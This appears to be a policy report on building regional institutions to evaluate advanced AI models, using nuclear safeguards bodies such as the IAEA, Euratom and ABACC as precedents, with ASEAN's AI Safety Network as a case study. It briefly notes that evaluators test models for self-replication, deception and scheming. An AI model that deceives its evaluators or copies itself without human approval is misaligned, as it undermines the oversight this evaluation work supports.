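# Designing Regional Institutions for Third-Party Evaluation of Advanced AI

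## What regional safeguards bodies and AI evaluators do

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, a body that neither built nor sells an AI model tests it. Governments want such tests because they would otherwise depend on developers' own claims about what the most capable models can do. Most states cannot run the tests themselves, but several neighbouring states could set up a regional body to run them on behalf of them all. Nuclear energy offers two long-running precedents. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and European inspectors have worked across the member states of what is now the European Union since 1960. Both regional inspectorates share the task with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects worldwide.

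### Accounting for nuclear material

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that inspectorates use to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The uranium and plutonium that fuel power stations can be used in a bomb after further processing, so a state that promises to use them only for peaceful purposes has to let outsiders track them. The method is similar to a warehouse stocktake, but much of the material is powder, liquid or gas, so staff have to weigh and sample it instead of counting it.

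The operator of a plant keeps books for each material balance area, meaning a plant or part of a plant where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. At the end of a period it takes stock and closes the balance. A US Department of Energy glossary gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be in the plant.

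Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 2,100 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 kg and ships 5,100 kg, so its books show 2,000 kg. Staff weigh the remaining uranium and find 1,994 kg, which leaves 6 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). Somebody may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly off. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors combine the measurement errors in the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock into one standard deviation for MUF, written σ. They assume nothing is missing unless the observed MUF falls outside an interval around zero, usually two or three σ wide on each side. If σ is 4 kg in this plant, the narrower interval runs from −8 to +8 kg, and a MUF of 6 kg is no reason for alarm. A MUF of 20 kg would fall outside even the wider interval, which runs from −12 to +12 kg.

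A wider interval produces fewer false alarms but misses more real losses. With two σ, a plant that has lost nothing will still trigger an alarm in about 4.5% of balances; with three σ, the rate drops to about 0.3%. Where measurement is poor or the plant is very large, σ grows, and a real diversion can fall within the interval and go undetected. This problem does not arise at facilities that handle countable objects such as intact fuel assemblies. MUF there should be exactly zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or missing material.

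So far every figure has come from the operator, who may be lying. A diverter can leave the records untouched, so the books balance even though some containers hold less than their labels state. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring the containers. Measuring all of them takes too long, so inspectors draw a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for its size is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of containers, β is the inspectorate's accepted probability of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty to get the amount of concern. With 100 containers of about 20 kg each and an amount of concern of 75 kg, D is 4, and an inspectorate that accepts a 10% chance of missing the diversion must measure 44 containers. The formula applies when instrument error is negligible; otherwise, inspectors have to divide the sample among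 several methods, some quick and some precise.

Inspectors also check seals for tampering and take swipe samples from surfaces to detect activity that the operator has not declared. Finally, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the IAEA compares the state's declarations with its own inspection data and other information to draw a safeguards conclusion. For declared material, that conclusion depends on error rates the inspectorate chose in advance.

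### The IAEA, Euratom and ABACC

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses inspectors to check that states around the world keep their promises to use nuclear material and technology only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, a nearly global coverage that few international regimes match.

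Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is as old as the IAEA. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed its treaty in Rome in 1957, and its members today are the EU member states. The European Commission carries out the inspections. Under Article 77, it must satisfy itself that nuclear materials in the member states "are not diverted from their intended use as declared by the users", and that the Community meets any safeguards obligations it has accepted towards outside countries or international organisations. The rule on diversion covers any departure from the user's own declaration, not only use in weapons, and it applies to civil plants in France even though France has nuclear weapons. The Commission formed its body of inspectors in May 1960, and by the end of that year they had inspected installations in every member state that had them. The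 system covered about 140 installations and 29 mines in the 1960s, and around 700 installations by 2017.

ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, is younger and has only two members. Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 and began to exchange information about their programmes. A second treaty, in 1991, committed both to exclusively peaceful use and created the agency, based in Rio de Janeiro. According to ABACC, its mission is to verify that all nuclear materials and facilities in the two countries serve only peaceful purposes. It runs a common accounting system for both countries, and inspectors from each check the other's plants. The agency counted its 1,000th inspection in 2000 and its 3,000th in 2018, an average of roughly 110 a year. Since 1994, a Quadripartite Agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and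 the IAEA has governed how the regional and global inspectorates work together.

### Testing an AI model

The AI model behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A computer combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Examining the parameters seldom reveals what the model can do, so evaluators rely mostly on testing it.

The best-known public evaluator is the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists four kinds of work the institute does. In capability testing, evaluators give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. Human uplift studies test whether a model makes a dangerous job easier by comparing people who have its help with people who do not. In red-teaming,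 testers attack the model as a hostile user would. Safeguard evaluation measures how well the refusals and filters a developer has added withstand misuse.

In August 2026, Marta Granados Hernández reported for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, that the British institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI had fixed all of them before release. Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, in Berkeley, tests whether models can replicate themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and scheming.

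A regional body might care more about language than a laboratory in London or California does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models produced more harmful content in languages with little training data, languages that standard safety tests rarely cover. Researchers outside government have done much of the testing in African languages. Masakhane, an African research community, built AfroBench, which has 15 tasks across 64 African languages. It measures general ability rather than safety, and many of its tasks were adapted from English datasets, so a low score may reflect the adaptation as well as the model.

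Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or the equipment supplier. They also say the evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and their institution must last long enough to keep doing so. This requires computing power, access to the model, test datasets, software for running and scoring tests, and money. An outside evaluator that has to rely on the developer for any of these is less independent than the term "third-party" suggests.

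### The International Network

Government evaluators also have an association, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The membership was the same when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

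The Network aims to build a shared science of measurement. Its members compare methods and publish guidance, and they have run a few joint tests. It has no inspectorate, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as informal. It is therefore far from being an IAEA for AI. Several proposals would create such a body, but no institution yet fills that role.

The Network has produced some agreement on how to test and what to report. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out the common ground. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design the test, and state it in their report. The report should describe each evaluation separately, giving the methods and the reasons for choosing them in enough detail for others to repeat the work. It should explain how the evaluators tried to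 draw out the model's best performance, known as elicitation, or state that they aimed for ordinary use. It should also include estimates of uncertainty and headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

The Network's first full guidance document followed in July. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it gives more working detail on matters such as the settings under which a model generates its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and the logs evaluators should keep. Some questions remain open. In February, members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, or on how much to publish when a description of the test could help an attacker. The Canadian institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods while withholding the hazardous material.

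### How few states can test

Membership of the Network does not prove that a state has a working laboratory. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of the joint tests up to October 2026 and found that eight of the ten members had run models at least once. They found no documented run by Canada or Kenya, though both had contributed translation, annotation and analysis, and Kenya had also written new test tasks. The records may be incomplete, and Canada at least may have preferred to contribute in those ways. The eight included the EU's AI Office, the nearest thing to a regional AI evaluator now in operation.

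The number of institutes outside the Network is uncertain, partly because a count can include institutes that are years away from testing anything. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having established institutes since 2024, but this overstates Germany's progress. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute only in June 2026, and that by September four cities were still competing to host it and its mandate was unsettled.

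*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public evidence to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 40%, so at most nine, had reasonably stable arrangements for red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income countries, which scored better overall, so the share among all countries is probably a good deal lower.

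Evaluators are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was, according to CEPA, the only body outside the United States that got access to assess it. The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

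### Counting material and measuring behaviour

Nuclear inspectors and AI evaluators both check the claims of somebody who has an interest in the result, but they check very different things. If 75 kg of uranium leaves a plant, the plant has 75 kg less, and a sufficiently careful stocktake will show it. Copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the copy, and AI evaluators have no equivalent of the material balance. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, anyone can download a copy, and nobody knows how many exist.

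Software can also change after an evaluation, whereas uranium under an intact seal is still the material an inspector measured. A developer can retrain a model overnight or connect it to new tools, and people who download an open-weight model can retrain it too. An evaluation result therefore applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

Safeguards statistics apply only partly to AI evaluation. If a model fails a hacking task in all 50 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 6% for that task, with those tools and instructions. Better instructions might raise the rate to 30%. A better scale in a nuclear plant reduces uncertainty about a fixed amount of material, whereas better elicitation changes the performance being measured. The safeguards test also relies on knowing that MUF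 should be zero if nothing is missing. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the book inventory to compare their results with, because nobody knows in advance what a new model should be able to do.

Ordinary computing can close part of the gap. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets an evaluator confirm that a model file is the one it tested last month, much as a seal does for a container. But people usually use a model within a system to which the developer has added instructions, filters and tools, and the same model file can behave differently in different systems. The Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but by early 2026 they had not settled on how best to do it.

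## Deciding whether to build a regional body and what it should test

A state without a test laboratory has five ways to find out how an AI model behaves. It can build a national institute, join a loose network of evaluators, set up a regional body with its neighbours, hire private evaluators, or rely on reports that another state publishes. A government can combine these and start with the cheap ones while it negotiates the expensive ones. The table gives rough judgements of how they compare.

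| Option | Cost to the state | Time to first results | Independence | Influence over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | High | Years | High, if it has its own computing power and staff | Depends on the law and the size of the market |
| Loose network | Low | Months, for joint tests only | Rests on the members that have laboratories | Little |
| Regional body | Moderate | Several years | High towards developers, but members may interfere | Larger, if members act together |
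| Private evaluators | Moderate, paid per test | Weeks to months | Varies with who else pays them | Little |
| Another state's reports | Almost none | Immediate | Rests on the publishing state | None |

### What each option buys

Relying on foreign reports is a sensible start, but the country that publishes them chooses which models, risks and languages to test. British findings about biological weapons are useful in Indonesia because the biology is the same there, but they do not help an Indonesian ministry find out how a model answers a farmer's questions in Javanese.

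Private evaluators will test whatever the client asks. But the client needs the expertise to write the contract and judge the work, and a state without a laboratory tends to lack it. An evaluator that earns money from developers, or depends on them for access, also has a reason to go easy on them. Legislation can reduce that dependence. Australia's government has promised to introduce AI safety standards to parliament in early 2027. The standards would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

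Members of a network such as the International Network see new methods early. A state without a laboratory can contribute, as Kenya has, but it cannot order a test of a model that only it is worried about.

A country can build its own institute, as Malaysia plans to do. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that the country's digital minister told parliament in November 2026 about a planned Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which would concentrate on research, testing and assessment. Setting up an institute takes time even in a rich country, and Germany is still looking for a city to host its own. An institute also doesn't bring much influence by itself, since even Britain's relies on developers' goodwill.

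The financial case for pooling depends on how much of a laboratory's cost stays the same however many countries it serves. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's test software, computing power and permanent technical team cost $20 million a year, and that covering each country's languages and public services adds $1 million. Eleven separate laboratories would cost $231 million a year, while one shared laboratory would cost $31 million, or about $2.8 million per country. Pooling saves a lot whenever fixed costs are a large share of the total, but it would save very little if nearly all the money went to local reviewers.

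Setting up a shared regional body takes time. Euratom took about three years to go from its treaty to its first inspectors, and Argentina and Brazil took eleven years to go from their first nuclear agreement to ABACC.

A regional body may also give its members more influence, because a developer can ignore a request for a test more easily when it comes from one small country than from a whole region. Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, put sales in Southeast Asia's digital economy at more than $300 billion in 2025. That market gives the region's governments bargaining power only if all of them would keep out a product whose developer refused the test. If one member lets the product in anyway, the developer loses little by refusing.

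### Inspecting other people's models

ABACC and Euratom inspect nuclear plants inside their own member states, but most regional AI bodies would mainly test models that companies outside the region built. This difference in jurisdiction weakens the nuclear precedent more than any technical difference between uranium and software does.

A government controls the nuclear plants on its territory, so when Brazil agreed to admit Argentine inspectors, it could order its plant operators to let them in. In return, it got the right to inspect Argentine plants. Southeast Asian governments cannot make a similar deal over a model from California or Hangzhou, because none of them can order the developer to give inspectors access, and none has comparable facilities to offer in exchange. They can promise each other access to their own laboratories and data centres, but the model they are worried about may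 never have been developed or run there.

Governments in the region can still control the use of AI systems by refusing to buy them, setting conditions for their sale, or forbidding hospitals to rely on them. A regional AI body would therefore resemble an agency that checks imported medicines more than a nuclear inspectorate. Such an agency has power over the product at the border, but it can inspect the factory only if the manufacturer or the manufacturer's government agrees. The comparison fails for open-weight models, which people can download without a border check.

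Mutual suspicion made ABACC necessary and shaped its design. Neighbours that all import their AI models have little reason to suspect each other of hiding anything, so they can do without the most delicate parts of that design.

Two kinds of region are exceptions. Some, like the European Union, have their own developers, and the EU's AI Office also has legal powers over foreign companies that sell there. Others host large data centres. When an American company serves its model from a building in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, the model's parameters are stored inside the region, and the host government could in principle let inspectors enter. It is less clear what inspectors could usefully learn there, because the company would still keep its training records in the United States.

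### Three possible mandates

A regional body could do three different jobs. Import testing examines foreign models before they are used locally. Home inspection checks developers and data centres in member states. Deployment testing examines the finished systems people in the region use, in their own languages and in public services.

Most people who hear of an AI safety institute imagine import testing, in which evaluators test a new model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, before or soon after its release, and advise governments whether to allow or buy it. This work needs the most skilled staff and the deepest access to models, and American restrictions on who may use the most capable models can rule it out. It also overlaps with what the British institute and others already do. A region can reduce the overlap by repeating only a small sample of a developer's published tests. If the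 results differ widely from the developer's, members have a reason to distrust the developer's other results.

Home inspection is closest to what ABACC and Euratom do. Inspectors could check whether a developer has declared its large training runs, whether it protects its model files from theft, and whether the version it offers to customers is the one it submitted for testing. Member states can grant inspection rights by treaty because the sites are on their own soil. But many regions have few developers or data centres, and an inspectorate with nothing to inspect would quickly lose its staff.

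Deployment testing examines a particular system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits. The government that pays for the system can include a right to test it in the contract, so evaluators do not depend on the model developer's voluntary cooperation. Evaluators need staff who speak the users' language and know the benefit rules, and a laboratory in London is unlikely to have them. The risk is probably also greatest in the languages that foreign laboratories test least.

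A test comparing a chatbot's safety in two languages needs enough questions to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose evaluators ask a chatbot 400 questions in English and a comparable 400 in Khmer, and it gives dangerous advice in 2% of the English answers and 6% of the Khmer ones. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94)/400, or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 questions in each language, the same rates would give an interval from about −4 to 12 points, and the evaluators could not tell whether Khmer speakers were worse off.

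Each language therefore needs hundreds of questions and people to check the answers, so this part of the cost grows with every language added. Pooling saves less here than in import testing, but countries can still share software and reviewer training, and some share a language. Malay is an official language in Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei, and Indonesian is closely related to it.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

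The most developed plan outside Europe comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven members. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN (2025) adopted a declaration on establishing an ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had promoted the idea. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* describes a feasibility study and a consultation with members, and dates the project's endorsement to January 2025.

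Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* classifies the network as voluntary. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, ministers still had to settle how the network would operate and how to pay for it over the long term, and Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal. In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) outlined a plan for a dedicated secretariat under a governing council of senior officials. Its work would cover best practice, research, training and cooperation with outside partners, including industry.

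The timetable has slipped. Two days after the declaration, Malaysia's digital minister said that the headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026 (Engku Ab Latif, 2025, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*). In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and the minister confirmed Kuala Lumpur as the secretariat's home. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) gave the secretariat's purposes as capacity building and regulatory preparedness. In July, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao, said in Shanghai that AI SAFE "will be formally established within this year". By late November no public report had announced its opening, and no model tests had been published. The November summit's paperwork may record a formal launch, but a working evaluator would probably have left more public evidence.

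AI SAFE's announced tasks are to coordinate, train and share good practice, so it would not have been a regional test laboratory even if it had started on schedule. In this respect it resembles the International Network more than ABACC. A secretariat of this kind could become an evaluator if members later gave it staff, computers and a mandate to test.

The computers exist, but on a small scale. In May 2026, ASEAN (2026) welcomed its first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to all members and delivers 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion calculations a second. That equals about four of Nvidia's H100 chips if the figure is for the 16-bit precision common in AI work, or about 60 if it is for the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so loading it would take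 at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. The facility may therefore be able to run the largest open-weight models, or only much smaller ones. ASEAN intends it for research in general, so evaluators would also have to share it.

Members have meanwhile been pursuing other plans. Singapore, which already has a working institute, takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027. Its reported priorities centre on the use of AI, including shared tools for the region's firms (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, but he did so at the United Nations (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (Astro Awani, 2026) reports Indonesia's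 call for a joint ASEAN framework for governing AI, along with a warning that unequal access to the technology could widen existing gaps in the region.

Outside powers are also offering help. During the summit in Manila in November 2026, Australia announced a digital package with ASEAN that includes AI safety standards, though its prime minister gave little detail on funding. Japan agreed to a partnership on AI safety and security, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). Malaysia asked for closer work with China on safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). These partners could supply the money and expertise that AI SAFE lacks, but they could also leave it with several incompatible sets of tests, each designed by a government that has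 its own developers or allies to protect.

### Africa, Latin America and the Gulf

No joint body in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf is publicly known to evaluate AI models. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, with a programme running to 2030. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali backed a declaration proposing a $60 billion AI fund. Both documents deal mainly with skills, infrastructure, investment and governance. Africa's practical basis for evaluation is Kenya's membership of the International Network and the language tests built by research groups such as Masakhane. These would suit deployment testing far better than import testing.

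Latin American governments signed a declaration on AI ethics in Santiago in October 2023 and met again in Montevideo a year later to agree on another declaration and a roadmap. Neither meeting created an evaluator. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence has worked with institutions in other countries to develop Latam-GPT, an open language model. Evaluators could use the regional texts and expertise its builders have gathered, but the builders should not evaluate their own model. ABACC is also based in the region, but its remit and its inspectors' skills are limited to nuclear matters.

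The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council are in a different position, because some of them build models and host very large data centres. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has an Arabic model called ALLaM. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. A Gulf body would therefore have developers and data centres to inspect within its own region. However, the Gulf states compete with each other for this business and might not welcome a neighbour's inspectors.

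### The case against a regional body

One objection to a regional body is that it would repeat tests done elsewhere. If the British institute has already tested a model for hacking ability, a second laboratory running the same test takes up scarce experts' time and may find nothing new. However, a second test can catch errors in the first. If each of two laboratories misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But laboratories that share tools and methods tend to make the same mistakes, and then the second adds little. The objection is therefore serious for import testing but barely applies to deployment testing in Khmer or Lao, which few others do.

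A regional body can also duplicate its own members' work. Kuala Lumpur is due to house both AI SAFE's secretariat and a national institute. ASEAN members have agreed to recognise each other's approvals for cars, and in May ASEAN was preparing guidance on putting that arrangement into practice. Members could do the same for AI evaluations, which would avoid repeated tests without a joint laboratory. That would work between Singapore and Malaysia once Malaysia's institute is running. Laos has no laboratory of its own, so it would have to accept other countries' results permanently.

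Slow consensus is a more serious problem. ASEAN decides by consensus, which becomes harder to reach with every added member. If each government has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, two governments will both accept it about 90% of the time, but all eleven will accept it only 57% of the time. Real governments bargain and persuade each other, so the true odds are better, but the bargaining takes years, and an AI model can be obsolete within months. ASEAN's new digital economy agreement, which ministers signed in November 2026, took several years to negotiate, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). ASEAN's leaders announced a regional centre for public health emergencies in November 2020, during a pandemic, and in May 2026 they were still looking forward to its establishment.

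Supporters can answer that members need consensus to create a body, but not to run each test. A founding agreement can let the director choose which models to test and publish the results without a vote. A few willing states can also go first, as Euratom's six founders did. ASEAN's charter allows this for economic commitments, if all members first agree to the arrangement. These answers seem sound to the extent that governments give up the veto, because a body whose members can block an embarrassing report will be slow and will lack independence.

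Members are also unequal. Singapore has an institute that has already run models in international joint tests, whereas Timor-Leste is a new member with a small economy. Singapore may ask why it should share, and the others may fear that it will run everything. Funding adds to the problem, because the charter has members fund the ASEAN secretariat in equal shares. If a laboratory were funded the same way and the poorest member could afford $300,000 a year, the eleven members would contribute $3.3 million in total, about a tenth of the budget in the earlier example. Contributions that rise with national income would remove that limit, but richer members would then expect more say. Deployment testing would reduce the imbalance a little, because Cambodia and Laos would bring language skills that Singapore cannot easily buy.

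The last worry is that members will settle on the weakest standard that all of them can accept. A model could then carry a regional stamp of approval after an easy test, which is worse than no stamp if people trust it. The best protection is to separate measurement from approval. The body might report, for example, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 6% of its answers in Khmer, and each government would decide whether that is acceptable. One government might allow 10% for a tourist guide, and another only 1% for a medical service. Members would still have to agree on how to measure, and a government that wants a local product to look good could press for easier questions.

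### A short test for choosing a mandate

Four questions, taken in order, should be enough for a group of states to choose a mandate or to decide against a regional body.

1. Does anyone already publish results that answer the members' main worries? If so, they should use those results and spend their money on the gaps.
2. Do the member states have developers or data centres that could cause serious harm, and would they let each other's inspectors in? If both answers are yes, home inspection is worth its cost. The Gulf could say yes to the first part, and nobody knows about the second.
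3. Can the members get access to new foreign models early enough to act, and would they all delay or refuse a model that failed? Without both, import testing produces reports that change nothing, and the members should leave it to better-placed laboratories.
4. Do public services in several member states use AI systems in languages that outside evaluators neglect, and can those governments write testing rights into their contracts? Then deployment testing can start with two or three willing states and a modest budget.

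For Southeast Asia, the answer to the third question is probably no today, but the answer to the fourth could be yes. States that answer no to the last three questions have no good reason to build a regional body yet, and should join a network or hire evaluators when they need them.

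## Setting up inspection between rivals

Home inspection requires governments to open their own sites to a neighbour. Argentina and Brazil opened some of their most secret buildings to each other, almost twenty years after the first visits by engineers.

### From the dam dispute to ABACC

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were developing nuclear technology, some of it outside international safeguards. Both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Their worst quarrel, however, was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná river. Argentina feared that it would leave too little water for a dam planned downstream. When Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits of nuclear cooperation with Argentina in a 1974 memorandum, President Ernesto Geisel wrote on it that cooperation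 would have to wait until the two countries had resolved pending issues, including Itaipu. Bandarra (2025), in *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, found the note in the archives.

The director of Argentina's Atucha nuclear power station received a Brazilian engineer in 1973 and a delegation from Brazil's war college in 1974. He argued that working together would answer accusations abroad that either country wanted a bomb. In 1974 West Germany, which hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors, suggested a South American version of Euratom called SUDATOM. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, proposed that the two countries renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's plants. Brazil turned down both ideas, while Argentina's foreign ministry liked Findley's. Mutual inspection was therefore a familiar idea fourteen years before the two countries signed a treaty on it, and the main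 obstacle was Brazil's reluctance.

In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels and limits for the dams. Seven months later João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina in more than four decades, and the two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. The agreement covered research on power reactors, exchanges of nuclear material, uranium prospecting and fuel manufacture, according to *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999), a summary of a workshop with former officials. Neither government renounced nuclear weapons or agreed to inspections.

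Argentina's military government fell after losing the Falklands war of 1982, in which Brazil had quietly helped Argentina. In 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, and it told Brazil first. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, slightly for most power-station fuel and much further for a bomb, so the news could have alarmed Brazil. Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian president elected that year, pressed for mutual inspections. Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, was open to them but died before taking office in 1985, and his successor, José Sarney, did not support the plan. In November 1985 Alfonsín and Sarney settled for a joint declaration on nuclear policy, which committed both countries to peaceful use and set up a working group.

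The technical experts met every month, alternating between the two countries, to design what ABACC's directors later described to Dunlap (2022, *ABACC to the future*) as "a sort of mini-IAEA". Meanwhile the governments traded visits. Argentine officials saw a Brazilian navy laboratory in December 1986, and Sarney toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September Sarney wrote to Alfonsín before announcing that Brazil could enrich uranium too. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and in November Brazilian officials went to Argentina's plant at Ezeiza for recovering plutonium from used fuel. Presidential tours verify very little, since nobody weighs nuclear material on them. But Argentina had kept Pilcaniyeu closed to the public until Sarney came, and a government that didn't return such an invitation would have drawn attention.

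The last steps came quickly under two new presidents, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil. In September 1990 Collor threw a spadeful of lime at Cachimbo, an Amazon base where Brazil's military had dug shafts for a nuclear test. On 28 November he and Menem announced a common system of accounting and control for nuclear material in both countries. Technical staff took about a year to draft the system.

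The Argentine and Brazilian scientists had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Marco Marzo, who took part and later headed ABACC, recalled their surprise when the presidents asked for a separate organisation. The negotiators had come to worry that if Brazilian officials found something odd in an Argentine plant, one government would in effect be accusing the other. The treaty of 18 July 1991 therefore created ABACC to receive such findings, and the agency began work a year later.

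### Why they agreed

Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed, credited engineers and technicians, who she said came to trust each other before the politicians did and passed that trust upward. Many of these engineers and technicians had trained together in Europe and the United States. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, reports that scientists on neither side seriously expected the other to build a bomb, though he describes the evidence as anecdotal. Shared training saved time later. Participants in Doyle's workshop said that American courses on safeguards had given both sides a common technical language, which helped ABACC carry out its first inspections within six months. But engineers had been on good terms since the early 1970s without getting any inspections, so their friendship cannot explain the timing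 of the agreement.

Democratisation does not fully explain the cooperation, because military governments settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) stresses that the reconciliation began before either country had returned to democracy and while trade between them was still modest. Civilian presidents did open the secret plants, and they had domestic reasons to do so. Alfonsín wanted international commitments to help him control his own armed forces. Sarney faced a stronger military and put off a formal system, while Collor was able to limit the military's role and agreed to one. A president's control over the armed forces may therefore have mattered more than having been elected, although one pair of countries is thin evidence for a general rule.

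A US law of 1978 blocked nuclear exports to countries that would not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Argentina and Brazil resented this, and Spektor argues that they drew together partly to shield their programmes from such demands. Inspecting each other appealed to them because it might make the NPT unnecessary. Most participants in Doyle's workshop thought that the United States had little direct influence, and some believed that its export controls had made both countries more stubborn. Yet the controls delayed projects and raised their costs. The United States, Canada and Germany were not ready to lift them for a purely bilateral system, so Argentina and Brazil had a strong commercial reason to bring in the IAEA.

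Many of the people who tell this history took part in it. Mallea and colleagues warn that former officials tend to describe the cooperation as smoother than the documents show, because both countries still use its success to resist more intrusive inspection.

The rivalry may have been milder than outsiders believed. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the two countries were political rivals but never became nuclear rivals. By 1984, according to Spektor, Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. However, *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, reports that Sarney confirmed in 2005 that Brazil's military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. Spektor accepts that some officers wanted a weapons programme, but he found that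 they never prevailed. If he is right, ABACC is good evidence that inspection can keep moderate suspicion from growing, but no evidence that it can stop an arms race already under way.

### How the crossed inspections work

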